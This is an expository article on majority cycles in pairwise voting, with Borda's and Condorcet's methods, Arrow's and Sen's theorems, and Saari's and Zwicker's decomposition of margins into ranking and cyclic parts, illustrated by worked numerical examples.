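# Condorcet cycles in pairwise vote tallies: Saari's decomposition and the methods for removing them

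## Pairwise votes and majority cycles

A majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, occurs when majority preferences form a loop. For example, more voters prefer A to B than B to A, more prefer B to C than C to B, and more prefer C to A than A to C. A cycle can arise whenever voters rank three or more candidates, even if each voter's ranking is consistent. Condorcet cycles are named after the marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who described them in 1785. His observation is one of the foundations of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions.

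When pairwise results form a cycle, comparing candidates two at a time yields no winner, even though it seems like the obvious way to find out whom the voters prefer. Theorists disagree about the remedy. The American mathematician Donald Saari splits pairwise results into a part that behaves like a ranking and a part that is purely cyclic, and he would discard the cyclic part. Others would remove just enough of that part to break the cycle, or would leave majority results as they are.

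### Profiles, tallies and margins

A profile lists how many voters hold each ranking of the candidates. ABC stands for the ranking with A first, B second and C third. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, so six numbers describe a three-candidate profile. The profile determines the pairwise tally for any two candidates, which is the number of voters who rank each one above the other. The margin of X over Y is the number of votes for X over Y minus the number for Y over X. If X has a margin of 5 over Y, Y has a margin of −5 over X.

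Jean-Charles de Borda's *On elections by ballot* gives an example with 21 voters that shows why full rankings matter. One voter ranks the candidates ABC, seven rank them ACB, seven BCA and six CBA. Under plurality voting, where each voter names only a favourite, A wins with 8 votes to B's 7 and C's 6. But 13 voters rank A last, so B and C each beat A by 13 to 8 in pairwise votes. C also beats B by 13 to 8. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a weaker third.

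C is the Condorcet winner in this election, meaning that C beats every other candidate in pairwise majority votes. A voting method is Condorcet-consistent if it always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Plurality voting is not Condorcet-consistent, since here it elects the candidate who loses to every other candidate.

### The paradox

Often there is no Condorcet winner. This can happen with only three voters, if their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Each tally is 2:1, so each margin in the cycle is 1.

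Each voter accepts two steps of the cycle "A over B", "B over C", "C over A" and rejects the third. The ABC voter rejects "C over A", the BCA voter rejects "A over B", and the CAB voter rejects "B over C". Each step therefore has two supporters and one opponent. These three ballots form a Condorcet triple. The mirror set, ACB, CBA and BAC, is also a Condorcet triple and produces the opposite cycle, in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A.

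Condorcet's own first example was less symmetrical. *The French Connection* (Barnett, 2020) describes it as having 60 voters, of whom 23 ranked the options ABC, 17 BCA, 2 BAC, 10 CAB and 8 CBA. A beats B by 33:27, B beats C by 42:18, and C beats A by 35:25, so a cycle can occur even when voters are spread across five of the six possible rankings rather than divided into three neat blocs.

Condorcet also counted the possible outcomes. Three candidates make three pairwise contests, which can come out in eight ways if none is tied. Six of these correspond to a ranking and two are cycles. Four candidates give 64 combinations of results, of which 24 correspond to rankings. Some of the other 40 still have a Condorcet winner, because A can beat everyone while B, C and D form a cycle.

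Most of what follows uses an example from Saari (2022), *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, Voting Theory, and the Traveling Salesperson Problem*. Of its 70 voters, 25 have the ranking ABC, 23 have BCA and 22 have CAB.

| Contest | Votes for the winner | Votes for the loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 25 + 22 = 47 | 23 | 24 |
| B over C | 25 + 23 = 48 | 22 | 26 |
| C over A | 23 + 22 = 45 | 25 | 20 |

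(Saari works with half of each margin, so his figures for the same election are 12, 13 and 10.)

All three majorities are large. 45 voters prefer C to A, 47 prefer A to B, and 48 prefer B to C, so whoever takes office, a large majority would have preferred another candidate. Even in the closest contest, C beats A by 45 to 25, nearly two to one. Holding the contests one after another doesn't resolve the cycle. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A meets C first, C wins and then loses to B. The candidate who enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

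### The Borda count as a sum of pairwise votes

Another approach, called a positional method, gives candidates a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot, and never more for a lower place than for a higher one. Plurality voting gives 1 point for first place and 0 for every other place. The Borda count uses equally spaced points: with n candidates, n−1 for first place, n−2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last.

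In the 70-voter election, A has 25 first places and 22 second places, for 25 × 2 + 22 = 72 points. B has 23 first places and 25 second places, for 71 points. C has 22 first places and 23 second places, for 67 points. The Borda ranking is therefore ABC.

A candidate's Borda score always equals the total of her votes in all her pairwise contests. A received 47 votes against B and 25 against C, for a score of 72. B received 23 against A and 48 against C, for a score of 71. C received 45 against A and 22 against B, for a score of 67.

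Borda himself proved that a candidate's Borda score equals the total number of votes she receives across her pairwise contests. The proof considers one ballot at a time. On a ballot with three candidates, the one in first place ranks above two rivals, so she gets two pairwise votes and two Borda points. The second-place candidate gets one of each, and the last-place candidate gets none. With n candidates, the one in place j ranks above n−j others, so she gets n−j pairwise votes and n−j points. Since the two counts agree on every ballot, their totals also agree.

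Margins give the same order. If N voters take part, the votes for X over Y come to half of N plus half of X's margin over Y. Adding over all n−1 rivals gives

Borda score of X = (n−1) × N/2 + half the sum of X's margins.

In the 70-voter election, A's margins are 24 and −20, which sum to 4. Adding half of that sum to the average Borda score of 70 gives A's Borda score, 72. B's margins sum to 2 and C's to −6. A lemma in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) states that X is ahead of Y in the Borda order exactly when X's margins over all the other candidates sum to more than Y's. The candidates' sums always add up to zero, because every margin appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) uses a centred Borda score that also adds up to zero across the candidates, and a negative score means that a candidate's ordinary Borda score is below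 the average.

Pairwise tallies are enough to determine the result of a Borda count, but not of a plurality vote. Two voters with the rankings ABC and CBA produce a 1:1 tie in every pairwise contest, and so do two voters with the rankings BAC and CAB. The Borda count is a three-way tie in both elections. Under plurality, however, A and C tie for the lead in the first election, while B and C tie for it in the second.

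### What Borda and Condorcet proposed

Borda and Condorcet were both members of the Paris Academy of Sciences. Condorcet announced his book to the Academy on 14 July 1784. Borda read his memoir there a week later, and a note in the printed version dates its ideas to a presentation of 16 June 1770. Brian (2008) reports in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents* that no historian has found any trace of that earlier presentation. The Academy printed the memoir in 1784, in its volume for 1781, and Condorcet's *Essai* followed in 1785. Brian finds no evidence of a scientific exchange between the two men, though modern writers often describe a debate and Condorcet did comment on Borda's method in print.

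Borda wanted each voter to rank all the candidates, and officials to add up points that were equally spaced from one place to the next. He argued that a voter who writes ABC gives no sign that B is closer to A than to C, so the step from first to second should count as much as the step from second to third. Since the voters are equals, a given place should also be worth the same on every ballot. He mentioned adding up each candidate's pairwise votes as an equivalent procedure, but set it aside because holding a separate contest between each pair of candidates would take too long.

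Condorcet also asked for full rankings, but he used them to see who won each pairwise tally. He considered the size of the victories only when the results contradicted one another. He wrote that one should then start from the propositions with the largest majorities and give up the weakest. In his 60-voter example the weakest is "A is better than B", at 33:27. Without it, the other two results give the ranking BCA, and B wins. Barnett explains that Condorcet's instructions for more than three candidates are so vague that scholars have had to guess what he meant.

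For Saari's 70 voters, Condorcet's rule drops C's victory over A and gives the ranking ABC, as does the Borda count. The two methods can disagree even when there is no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election in which 21 voters rank four candidates: three vote ABCD, five ACBD, seven BDCA and six CBDA. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13:8, B by 11:10 and D by 14:7. B loses to C by one vote but beats A by 13:8 and D by 21:0. B's pairwise votes total 44 and C's total 38, so the Borda count elects B.

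Whether B or C should win is still an open question. A defender of C can point out that a majority prefers C to B, and to every other candidate. A defender of B can reply that this majority is a single vote, whereas every voter ranks B above D and a third of them rank D above C. Condorcet granted that Borda's method was very simple and avoided many of the faults of plurality voting, but objected that it could still go against the majority. Barnett (2021) translates the passage in a classroom project also titled *The French Connection*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Saari and the philosopher Michael Dummett among those who would elect the Borda winner, and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who would elect the Condorcet winner.

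### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble extends well beyond these two proposals. He considered every method for turning the voters' rankings into a ranking for the group, and set five conditions. The method must accept any combination of rankings. It must always return a ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles. If every voter prefers X to Y, the group must too. No single voter may dictate the result regardless of how the others vote. The fifth condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of X and Y may depend only on how the voters order X and Y. Arrow's theorem is that with two or more voters and three or more candidates, no method meets all five conditions.

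Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except the requirement that the result be a ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes. The Borda count always returns a ranking but violates independence, and the same entry gives an example with 15 voters. Six rank the candidates XZWY, eight rank them ZXYW, and one ranks them YXZW. Z wins with 37 points to X's 36. If the last voter changes her ballot to XYWZ, X wins with 37 points to Z's 36. She still prefers X to Z and the other ballots are unchanged, so the pairwise tally is 8 to 7 in Z's favour both times.

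The Borda count needs no information beyond the pairwise tallies, but it uses all of them, which explains the reversal. When the voter moved X above Y and Z below W, she changed X's tally against Y and Z's tally against W, and both tallies affect the scores. Independence forbids using those other contests to decide between X and Z. Saari attributes the theorem's negative conclusion entirely to the cyclic element in the tallies.

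A tally can have a cyclic element even when the majority votes don't form a cycle. In the four-candidate election, B beats D by 21 votes and C beats D by 7. If margins added up like distances along a line, B would beat C by 14, but C beats B by 1. The mismatch is plainer in the 70-voter election, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A by 20. That 20-vote margin can be taken at face value, as the judgement of the 45 people who prefer C to A, but much of it may come from ballots that together form a cycle and favour no candidate. The margins split exactly into a part that behaves like a ranking and a part made of cycles, which raises the question of whether the cyclic part should count towards the result.

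## How pairwise margins split into a ranking part and a cyclic part

An election with n candidates has n(n−1)/2 pairs of candidates. Each pair needs only one margin, because Y's margin over X is minus X's margin over Y. Three candidates therefore have three margins, four have six and ten have 45. These margins form a vector in a space with one dimension for each pair. When two groups of voters pool their ballots, their margins add entry by entry, as vectors do. Any vector of margins is the sum of a ranking part, which contains no cycles, and a cyclic part, which consists only of cycles.

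### Margins that add up

Suppose each candidate has a position on a vertical line, and X's margin over Y is X's height above Y. If A is 4 above B and B is 8 above C, then A is 12 above C. For any three candidates,

margin(X,Y) + margin(Y,Z) = margin(X,Z).

*A New Way to Analyze Paired Comparison Rules* (Saari, 2014) calls this condition strong transitivity and treats cyclic departures from it as noise. Margins that satisfy it can always be written as differences between the candidates' positions on a line. To find the positions, put A at 0 and every other candidate X at margin(X,A). By the equation, each remaining margin is then the difference between two of these positions.

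Fixing A at 0 leaves the other n−1 positions free to take any value. If two sets of margins satisfy the equation, so do their sum and any multiple of either. The possible ranking parts therefore form a subspace with n−1 dimensions.

Ordinary transitivity is a weaker condition, because it concerns only who wins each contest. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by any margin. An example from Saari, with his half-margins doubled, has two groups of voters. In the first, A beats B by 4, B beats C by 4 and A beats C by 2, so the majority ranking is ABC. In the second, C beats B by 2, B beats A by 2 and C beats A by 4, so the majority ranking is CBA. When the groups vote together, A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and C beats A by 2, which is a cycle.

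The cycle in the pooled votes comes from the first group, even though neither group has a cycle on its own. The second group's margins add up exactly (2 + 2 = 4), so they have no cyclic part. The first group's margins don't add up (4 + 4 is not 2), so they do have a cyclic part, but their ranking part is large enough that the majority results still form a ranking. When the votes are pooled, the second group's margins cancel that ranking part and leave the cyclic part.

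### Margins made of cycles

In the simplest cycle, a three-cycle, A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, C beats A by 1, and every other margin is zero. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, if multiplying their matching entries and adding the products gives zero. For a three-cycle and any ranking part, this sum is margin(A,B) + margin(B,C) + margin(C,A), using the ranking part's margins. The first two terms add up to margin(A,C), which cancels margin(C,A), so every three-cycle is orthogonal to every ranking part.

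Longer cycles bring in nothing new. The four-cycle A→B→C→D→A, where each arrow points from winner to loser, is the sum of A→B→C→A and A→C→D→A. The first has C beating A and the second has A beating C, so these two steps cancel. A cycle that leaves A out is also a sum of three-cycles through A. For example, B→C→D→B is the sum of A→B→C→A, A→C→D→A and A→D→B→A. (Saari (2021), in *Seeking consistency with paired comparisons*, remarks that cycles without A can't be written this way, but this sum does it, and the dimension count in the same paper requires it.)

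So three-cycles through A are enough to build every cycle. There are (n−1)(n−2)/2 of them, one for each pair of other candidates. None is redundant, because the contest between X and Y occurs only in the one that contains A, X and Y. The whole space has n(n−1)/2 dimensions, and subtracting the n−1 dimensions of the ranking parts leaves (n−1)(n−2)/2. The cycles therefore span the space orthogonal to the ranking parts, and every vector of margins splits into a ranking part and a cyclic part in exactly one way.

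With three candidates, the ranking part has two dimensions and the cyclic part has one. With four candidates, each part has three dimensions, and with ten, the ranking part has nine and the cyclic part has 36. Saari concludes that we should expect cyclic effects when there are many candidates. The dimension count supports only the weaker claim that more candidates leave more room for cycles, because it doesn't measure how large the cyclic part is in real votes.

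### The formula and the Borda count

Let S(X) be the sum of X's margins over all the other candidates. The ranking part is then easy to compute:

ranking part of margin(X,Y) = (S(X) − S(Y)) / n.

The cyclic part adds nothing to S, because in any cycle each candidate beats one neighbour and loses to the other by the same amount, so her margins sum to zero. S(X) therefore comes entirely from the ranking part, where each margin is a difference between two positions, p(X) − p(Y). Adding these differences over all n candidates (X's difference from herself is zero) gives S(X) = n × p(X) − P, where P is the sum of everyone's positions. P is the same for every candidate, so S(X) − S(Y) = n × (p(X) − p(Y)), and dividing by n gives the formula.

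A candidate's Borda score is half of S plus a constant, so adding up Borda points removes the cyclic part and puts the candidates in order of S, as the ranking part does. The ranking part of margin(X,Y) is 2/n times the difference between X's and Y's Borda scores.

Saari proves that any linear method of extracting the ranking part from the margins is equivalent to the Borda count. *Voting, the symmetric group, and representation theory* (2007) shows that the Borda count and its reverse are the only positional methods whose results can be recovered from pairwise votes.

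The ranking part is also the set of additive margins closest to the real ones, as measured by the sum of squared differences. Saari infers from this that the Borda outcome reflects the voters' preferences most accurately. But this assumes that the outcome should consist of scores whose differences approximate the margins, and someone who only wants to know the winner has no particular reason to want such scores.

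### The 70-voter election

In the election with 25 ABC voters, 23 BCA and 22 CAB, the candidates' pairwise margins sum to 4 for A, 2 for B and −6 for C. The ranking part of the margin between two candidates is the difference between their sums, divided by three. The cyclic part is the rest of the margin.

| Contest | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 24 | 2/3 | 70/3 |
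| B over C | 26 | 8/3 | 70/3 |
| C over A | 20 | −10/3 | 70/3 |

The ranking part puts A above B by ⅔ of a vote and B above C by 2⅔, so it puts A above C by 3⅓ and gives the ranking ABC. C's 20-vote win over A is the cyclic part of 23⅓ in C's favour minus the ranking part of 3⅓ in A's favour.

Because the two parts are orthogonal, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the original margins, by Pythagoras's theorem. The squares of the three margins sum to 1,652, of which the ranking part accounts for 18⅔ and the cyclic part for 1,633⅓, or about 99%. The Borda count produces a ranking here, but A's lead over B in the ranking part is less than one vote in an electorate of 70.

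### A four-candidate election

The method works the same way with more candidates. In the 21-voter election where the Condorcet winner C lost the Borda count to B, the sums of margins are −15 for A, 25 for B, 13 for C and −23 for D. Because there are four candidates, the ranking part of each pairwise margin is the difference between the two candidates' sums divided by four.

| Contest | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
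|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| C over A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| C over D | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| B over A | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| B over D | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| D over A | 5 | −2 | 7 |

The majority results contain no cycle and rank the candidates CBDA. The Borda ranking is BCAD, which swaps the first two candidates and the last two. In those two contests, B against C and A against D, the cyclic part outweighs the ranking part and reverses the result. In the other four contests, the cyclic part changes only the size of the win.

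With four candidates, the cyclic part can differ in size between contests because it can combine several cycles. Here it is the sum of 9 times the cycle A→B→D→A, 4 times A→C→B→A, and 2 times A→D→C→A. In the contest between A and B, the first cycle gives A 9 votes and the second gives B 4, so A is ahead by 5.

The split also works when ballots contain ties. Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, gives an example with 28 voters. Sixteen rank A first, then B and C tied, then D. Eight rank B first, then C, then A and D tied. Four rank B and C tied for first, then D, then A. A beats B by 4, and the majority ranking is ABCD. The margins sum to 20 for A, 32 for B, 16 for C and −68 for D, so the Borda ranking is BACD. B leads A by 3 in the ranking part, but the cyclic part favors A by 7, so A wins by 4.

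The cyclic part of the margins depends on which candidates are running. If D withdraws from the 21-voter election, C still beats B by 1 and A by 5, and B still beats A by 5. The sums of margins are now 6 for C, 4 for B and −10 for A. C now wins the Borda count, even though no voter has changed how they rank A, B and C, and every voter ranked D below B.

Saari traces all such reversals to the cyclic part. Margins that add up exactly still do so after a candidate leaves, and the other candidates stay in the same order. But a cycle that loses a member is no longer a pure cycle. In the four-cycle A→B→C→D→A, all four candidates have equal Borda scores. If D is removed, A still beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A ties with C. A's margins now sum to 1, B's to 0 and C's to −1, so the four-way tie becomes the ranking ABC. This makes it harder to describe the cyclic part simply as error in the data,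 since some of it becomes a ranking when a candidate drops out.

### Spin and the circuit analogy

*The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count* (Zwicker, 1991) compares pairwise margins to electric currents. Each candidate is a junction in a circuit, and the wire between two candidates carries a current equal to their margin. In the cyclic part, as much current flows into each junction as flows out, so it only circulates. In the ranking part, the currents around any closed loop sum to zero, and current flows from candidates with positive total margins towards those with negative ones.

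Zwicker traces the mathematics of this split to Gustav Kirchhoff's 1847 work on circuits, and credits H. P. Young with first applying it to votes, in a 1974 paper on the axioms behind the Borda count. Statisticians use the same split under other names. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) divides paired comparisons into a ranking part ("gradient flow") and a cyclic part ("curl flow").

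With three candidates, a single number describes the cyclic part. Zwicker calls it the spin:

spin = margin(A,B) + margin(B,C) + margin(C,A).

The ranking part adds zero to this sum, and the cyclic part is the same in all three contests, so the cyclic part is a third of the spin. In the 70-voter election the spin is 24 + 26 + 20 = 70, which gives the 70/3 in the table. A negative spin means the cycle runs the other way, from A to C to B and back to A.

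Saari applies the same split to the travelling salesperson problem, the search for the shortest route that visits every stop once and returns to the start. When the length of a leg depends on the direction of travel, it can be measured as a difference from the average of the two directions. The ranking part of these differences sums to zero over any round trip, so only the cyclic part affects the total. A route planner would therefore discard the part that Saari wants to keep in an election. Whether the cyclic part is noise depends on the question and can't be determined from the algebra alone.

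### The cyclic part of a single ballot

Zwicker found that every individual ranking of three candidates has a cyclic part. This is surprising because no individual ranking is itself a cycle, which is also why majority cycles seem paradoxical.

A single voter with the ranking ABC gives margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for A over C. The sums of margins for A, B and C are 2, 0 and −2, so the ranking part is 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 4/3 for A over C. Subtracting this from the margins leaves a cyclic part of 1/3 for A over B, 1/3 for B over C and 1/3 for C over A. Each of these is one third of the ballot's spin, which is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

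The rankings BCA and CAB also have a spin of 1. The reversed rankings ACB, CBA and BAC each have a spin of −1 and a cyclic part of −1/3. An electorate's spin is therefore the number of voters with rankings from the first Condorcet triple (ABC, BCA and CAB) minus the number with rankings from the second. All 70 voters in the running example have rankings from the first triple, so their total spin is 70.

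Zwicker writes that each vote "consists of a cycle hidden by a mask". The mask is the ranking part, which in a single ballot is always large enough to hide the cycle. When many ballots are added together, their ranking parts may cancel while their cyclic parts reinforce one another, so that the cycle appears in the combined tally.

Cancelling whole Condorcet triples doesn't remove the entire cyclic part, because each leftover ballot still contributes 1/3 to it. The 70 ballots contain 22 complete triples, each with one ballot for each of the three rankings. Removing them leaves three ABC ballots and one BCA ballot, with margins of 2 for A over B, 4 for B over C and 2 for A over C. The first two margins add up to 6 rather than 2, so a cyclic part remains.

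Grzegorz Lissowski, commenting on a draft of the 1991 paper, found these fractions unintuitive, since a voter either prefers one candidate to another or doesn't. Zwicker answered that a vector of whole numbers can easily have components that aren't whole. More concretely, pairwise voting doesn't record how far apart the candidates are on the ballot. The ABC voter ranks A one place above B and two places above C, but each preference counts as one vote. Additive margins would require two votes for A over C.

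Saari shows that if voters do contribute one vote for each place between two candidates, the margins add up. In the 70-voter election, A's margin over C becomes 25 × 2 − 23 − 22 = 5, while A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 4. These margins (1 + 4 = 5) are the differences between the Borda scores of 72, 71 and 67. So the third of a vote comes from counting a two-place preference the same as a one-place preference, not from a hidden inconsistency in the voter. Someone who thinks both should count equally could accept the arithmetic and see nothing to correct.

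Ballots with only two levels have no cyclic part. If a voter ranks A first and B and C tied below, A's margin over C (1) equals A's margin over B (1) plus B's margin over C (0). This is Zwicker's explanation of why there are no majority cycles in approval voting, where voters approve or disapprove of each candidate.

### When the ranking part masks a cycle

For three candidates, the formula for the ranking part and the definition of spin together give

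3 × margin(A,B) = spin + S(A) − S(B),

and similarly for margin(B,C) and margin(C,A). The cycle A→B→C→A occurs when all three margins are positive, so the spin has to be larger than S(B) − S(A), S(C) − S(B) and S(A) − S(C). The opposite cycle occurs when the spin is smaller than all three. There is no cycle of strict majorities exactly when the spin lies between the smallest and the largest of these differences, or equals one of them. Zwicker calls this condition Borda dominance.

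If, for example, the Borda ranking is ABC, a cycle in the direction A→B→C→A agrees with that ranking in two contests and has to overturn only A's lead over C. That lead is the largest of the three, so the spin must exceed S(A) − S(C). A cycle in the opposite direction has to overturn both A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so the size of the spin must exceed the larger of those two gaps.

In the 70-voter election, S(A) − S(C) is only 10, far too small to prevent a spin of 70 from producing a cycle. An example from Saari has no cycle. Of its 33 voters, six rank the candidates ABC, nine ACB, one CAB, five CBA, two BCA and ten BAC. B beats A by 17 to 16 and C by 18 to 15, while A beats C by 25 to 8, so B is the Condorcet winner and the majority ranking is BAC. But the sums of margins are 16 for A, 4 for B and −20 for C, so the Borda ranking is ABC.

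The spin is −1 + 3 − 17 = −15. The gap between A and B is 12 and the gap between B and C is 24. If the size of the spin were below 12, the majority ranking would match the Borda ranking. A size of 15 is enough to reverse the contest between A and B, but not the one between B and C. The size would have to exceed 24 to reverse both and produce a visible cycle. Zwicker calls a cycle "overt" if it appears in the majority results and "hidden" if the ranking part conceals it.

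In this case we can identify the ballots responsible. Five voters hold each of the rankings BAC, ACB and CBA, forming five Condorcet triples. Among these 15 voters, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by 10 to 5. Among the other 18, A beats B by 4, B beats C by 8 and A beats C by 12, which is exactly the sum of the first two margins. B's 5-vote margin over A in the first group outweighs A's 4-vote margin in the second, so B beats A by one vote overall.

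Saari proves that the Borda and Condorcet winners can differ only when the margins have a cyclic part, because the majority ranking and the Borda ranking are the same if the margins add up exactly. With three candidates, the winners can differ only if the gap between the first two in the Borda ranking is also smaller than the gap between the last two, as it is here.

### Sen's theorem

In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen found a condition on ballots that prevents majority cycles. Three candidates can't form a cycle if, among the three, there is one whom no voter ranks first, one whom no voter ranks second, or one whom no voter ranks last. The condition holds, for example, when voters are divided along a left–right line and nobody puts the centrist last.

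Zwicker derives the theorem from spin. Pair each ranking with its reverse: ABC with CBA, BCA with ACB, and CAB with BAC. The first ranking in each pair has spin 1 and the second has spin −1. Let p, q and r be the number of voters with the first ranking minus the number with the second, for the three pairs in that order. Then

- margin(A,B) = p − q + r
- margin(B,C) = p + q − r
- margin(C,A) = −p + q + r.

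The first two margins sum to 2p, the last two to 2q, and the first and third to 2r. If all three margins have the same sign, p, q and r must therefore have that sign too. So a cycle can occur only if every ranking in one Condorcet triple has more supporters than its reverse. Zwicker calls this condition uniformly imbalanced spin.

Sen's condition rules that out. Each candidate holds each place in exactly two of the six rankings, one from each triple. For example, A is first in ABC and ACB. If nobody ranks A first, nobody has the ranking ABC, so p can't be positive, and nobody has ACB, so q can't be negative. The three numbers then can't all be positive or all be negative, so there is no cycle.

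The argument covers more elections than Sen's condition does. In one of Zwicker's examples, with his candidates relabelled, ten voters rank the candidates ABC and two CBA, twelve BCA and three ACB, and seven CAB and eight BAC. Each candidate appears first, second and last on some ballots, so Sen's condition fails. But p and q are positive and r is −1, so there is no cycle of strict majorities.

However, uniformly imbalanced spin doesn't guarantee a cycle. With thirteen BCA voters instead of twelve and six BAC voters instead of eight, p is 8, q is 10 and r is 1. All three are positive, but B beats A by 1, B beats C by 17 and C beats A by 3, so the ranking is BCA. The spin is 19, and a cycle would require more than 22.

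Zwicker also shows that ruling out uniformly imbalanced spin is equivalent to requiring that whenever X beats Y by at least k votes and Y beats Z by at least k, X also beats Z by at least k. The last example fails this test because B beats C by 17 and C beats A by 3, but B beats A by only 1. This form of transitivity is stronger than ordinary transitivity, which ignores the sizes of the margins, but weaker than the exact addition that holds in the ranking part.

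### Condorcet winners and losers in the Borda ranking

The Borda count doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner, but it never ranks her last. She beats every other candidate, so all her margins are positive and so is their sum. The sums for all the candidates add up to zero, so at least one other candidate has a negative sum and a lower Borda score. A Condorcet loser, who loses to every other candidate, has a negative sum, so the Borda count always ranks a Condorcet winner above a Condorcet loser. Saari points out that this holds even if the remaining candidates form a cycle.

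If the majority results form a ranking, that ranking places the candidate who comes first in the Borda count above the one who comes last. Saari works through the proof for three and four candidates. The gap between these two candidates is the largest in the ranking part, so a cyclic part big enough to reverse it would also reverse other contests, and the majority results would no longer form a ranking. In the 21-voter election, the majority ranking CBDA differs from the Borda ranking BCAD by swapping B with C and A with D, but it keeps B above D.

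With three candidates, these results guarantee that the Condorcet winner comes first or second in the Borda count. With more candidates, they guarantee much less. Suppose 11 voters have the ranking ABCD and 10 have CBDA. A is the first choice of a majority and beats each rival by 11 to 10. But the Borda scores are 42 for B, 41 for C, 33 for A and 10 for D, so A comes third. In the ranking part, B leads A by 4½ votes. The cyclic part favors A over B by 5½, and adding it gives A's one-vote win. The margins have this cyclic part even though no three voters form a Condorcet triple on any three candidates, since only two different rankings occur.

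## Saari's decomposition of the voters' rankings

Pairwise margins omit some of the information in the ballots, so a plurality result can change while every margin stays the same. Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, therefore split the profile itself into four parts, which account for every pairwise and positional result possible with three candidates.

### Six numbers and four parts

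Saari lists the rankings in the order ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA, BCA, BAC, so that each differs from the next by swapping two adjacent candidates. In this order, the profile of the 70-voter election is (25, 0, 22, 0, 23, 0). Profiles are vectors in a six-dimensional space, and pooling two electorates means adding their vectors.

Some of Saari's vectors have negative entries because they describe changes to an electorate. He calls the difference between two profiles with the same number of voters a profile differential. Its entries sum to zero, and an entry of −2 for CAB means two fewer CAB voters. Adding enough voters equally to all six rankings turns a differential into a real profile. For example, adding two voters to each ranking turns (1, 0, −2, 0, 1, 0) into (3, 2, 0, 2, 3, 2). The extra voters split evenly in every pairwise contest and give every candidate the same number of points, so they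 don't change who is ahead.

Every three-candidate profile is a combination of these vectors:

| Vector | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Basic A | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Basic B | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Basic C | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Condorcet | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Reversal A | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
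| Reversal B | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversal C | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The Basic A vector adds one voter to each ranking with A first and removes one from each ranking with A last. The Reversal A vector adds one voter to each ranking with A first or last and removes two from each ranking with A in the middle. The Condorcet vector adds one voter to each ranking in a Condorcet triple and removes one from each of the reversed rankings.

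The three Basic vectors sum to zero, so any two determine the third, and together they span two dimensions. The same is true of the three Reversal vectors. The Kernel and Condorcet vectors span one dimension each, for a total of six. The four parts are orthogonal, so each profile splits into them in exactly one way. The amount of each part needn't be a whole number.

### What each part does

With three candidates, a positional method can give 1 point for first place, s points for second and 0 for last, where s is between 0 and 1. Plurality voting has s = 0. The Borda count has s = ½, which halves its usual scores without changing the ranking. Antiplurality has s = 1, so each voter in effect votes against one candidate.

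| Part | Pairwise votes | Borda count | Other positional methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | all tied | all tied | all tied |
| Basic | a ranking, with margins that add up | the same ranking | the same ranking |
| Condorcet | a cycle with equal margins | no effect | no effect |
| Reversal | no effect | no effect | an effect that depends on s |

A Basic part with a copies of Basic A, b of Basic B and c of Basic C gives A a margin of 4(a − b) over B, and similarly for the other pairs. A's margin over B plus B's margin over C therefore equals A's margin over C. The same part changes A's positional score by 2a − b − c, whatever the value of s, and similarly for B and C. All positional methods and the pairwise votes therefore give the same ranking on the Basic part.

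One copy of the Condorcet vector adds 2 to A's margin over B, B's margin over C and C's margin over A. It does not change positional scores, because each candidate gains and loses one first place, one second place and one last place.

The Reversal vectors have the same entry for a ranking as for its reverse, so their votes cancel in every pairwise contest. Saari gives an example with 16 voters: three rank the candidates ABC, three CBA, five ACB and five BCA. Every pairwise contest is tied 8 to 8, and the Borda count is a three-way tie. But A wins under plurality, with 8 votes to B's 5 and C's 3. If every voter reversed their ranking, the profile wouldn't change, so A would still win under plurality.

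To see why positional methods disagree, write a candidate's score as

score = half her Borda score + (s − ½) × her number of second places.

Two positional methods can rank the candidates differently only if some candidates have more second places than others. The Kernel part gives all three candidates equally many second places, and the Basic and Condorcet parts leave everyone's number unchanged, so only the Reversal part can make these numbers unequal. One copy of Reversal A takes four second places from A and gives two each to B and C. This adds 2 to A's plurality score and subtracts 1 from each rival's. It has the opposite effect on antiplurality scores and no effect on Borda scores.

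The two pairs of voters from the discussion of the Borda count, ABC with CBA and BAC with CAB, gave the same pairwise ties but different plurality results. Subtracting the second pair's profile from the first's gives one third of (Reversal A − Reversal B).

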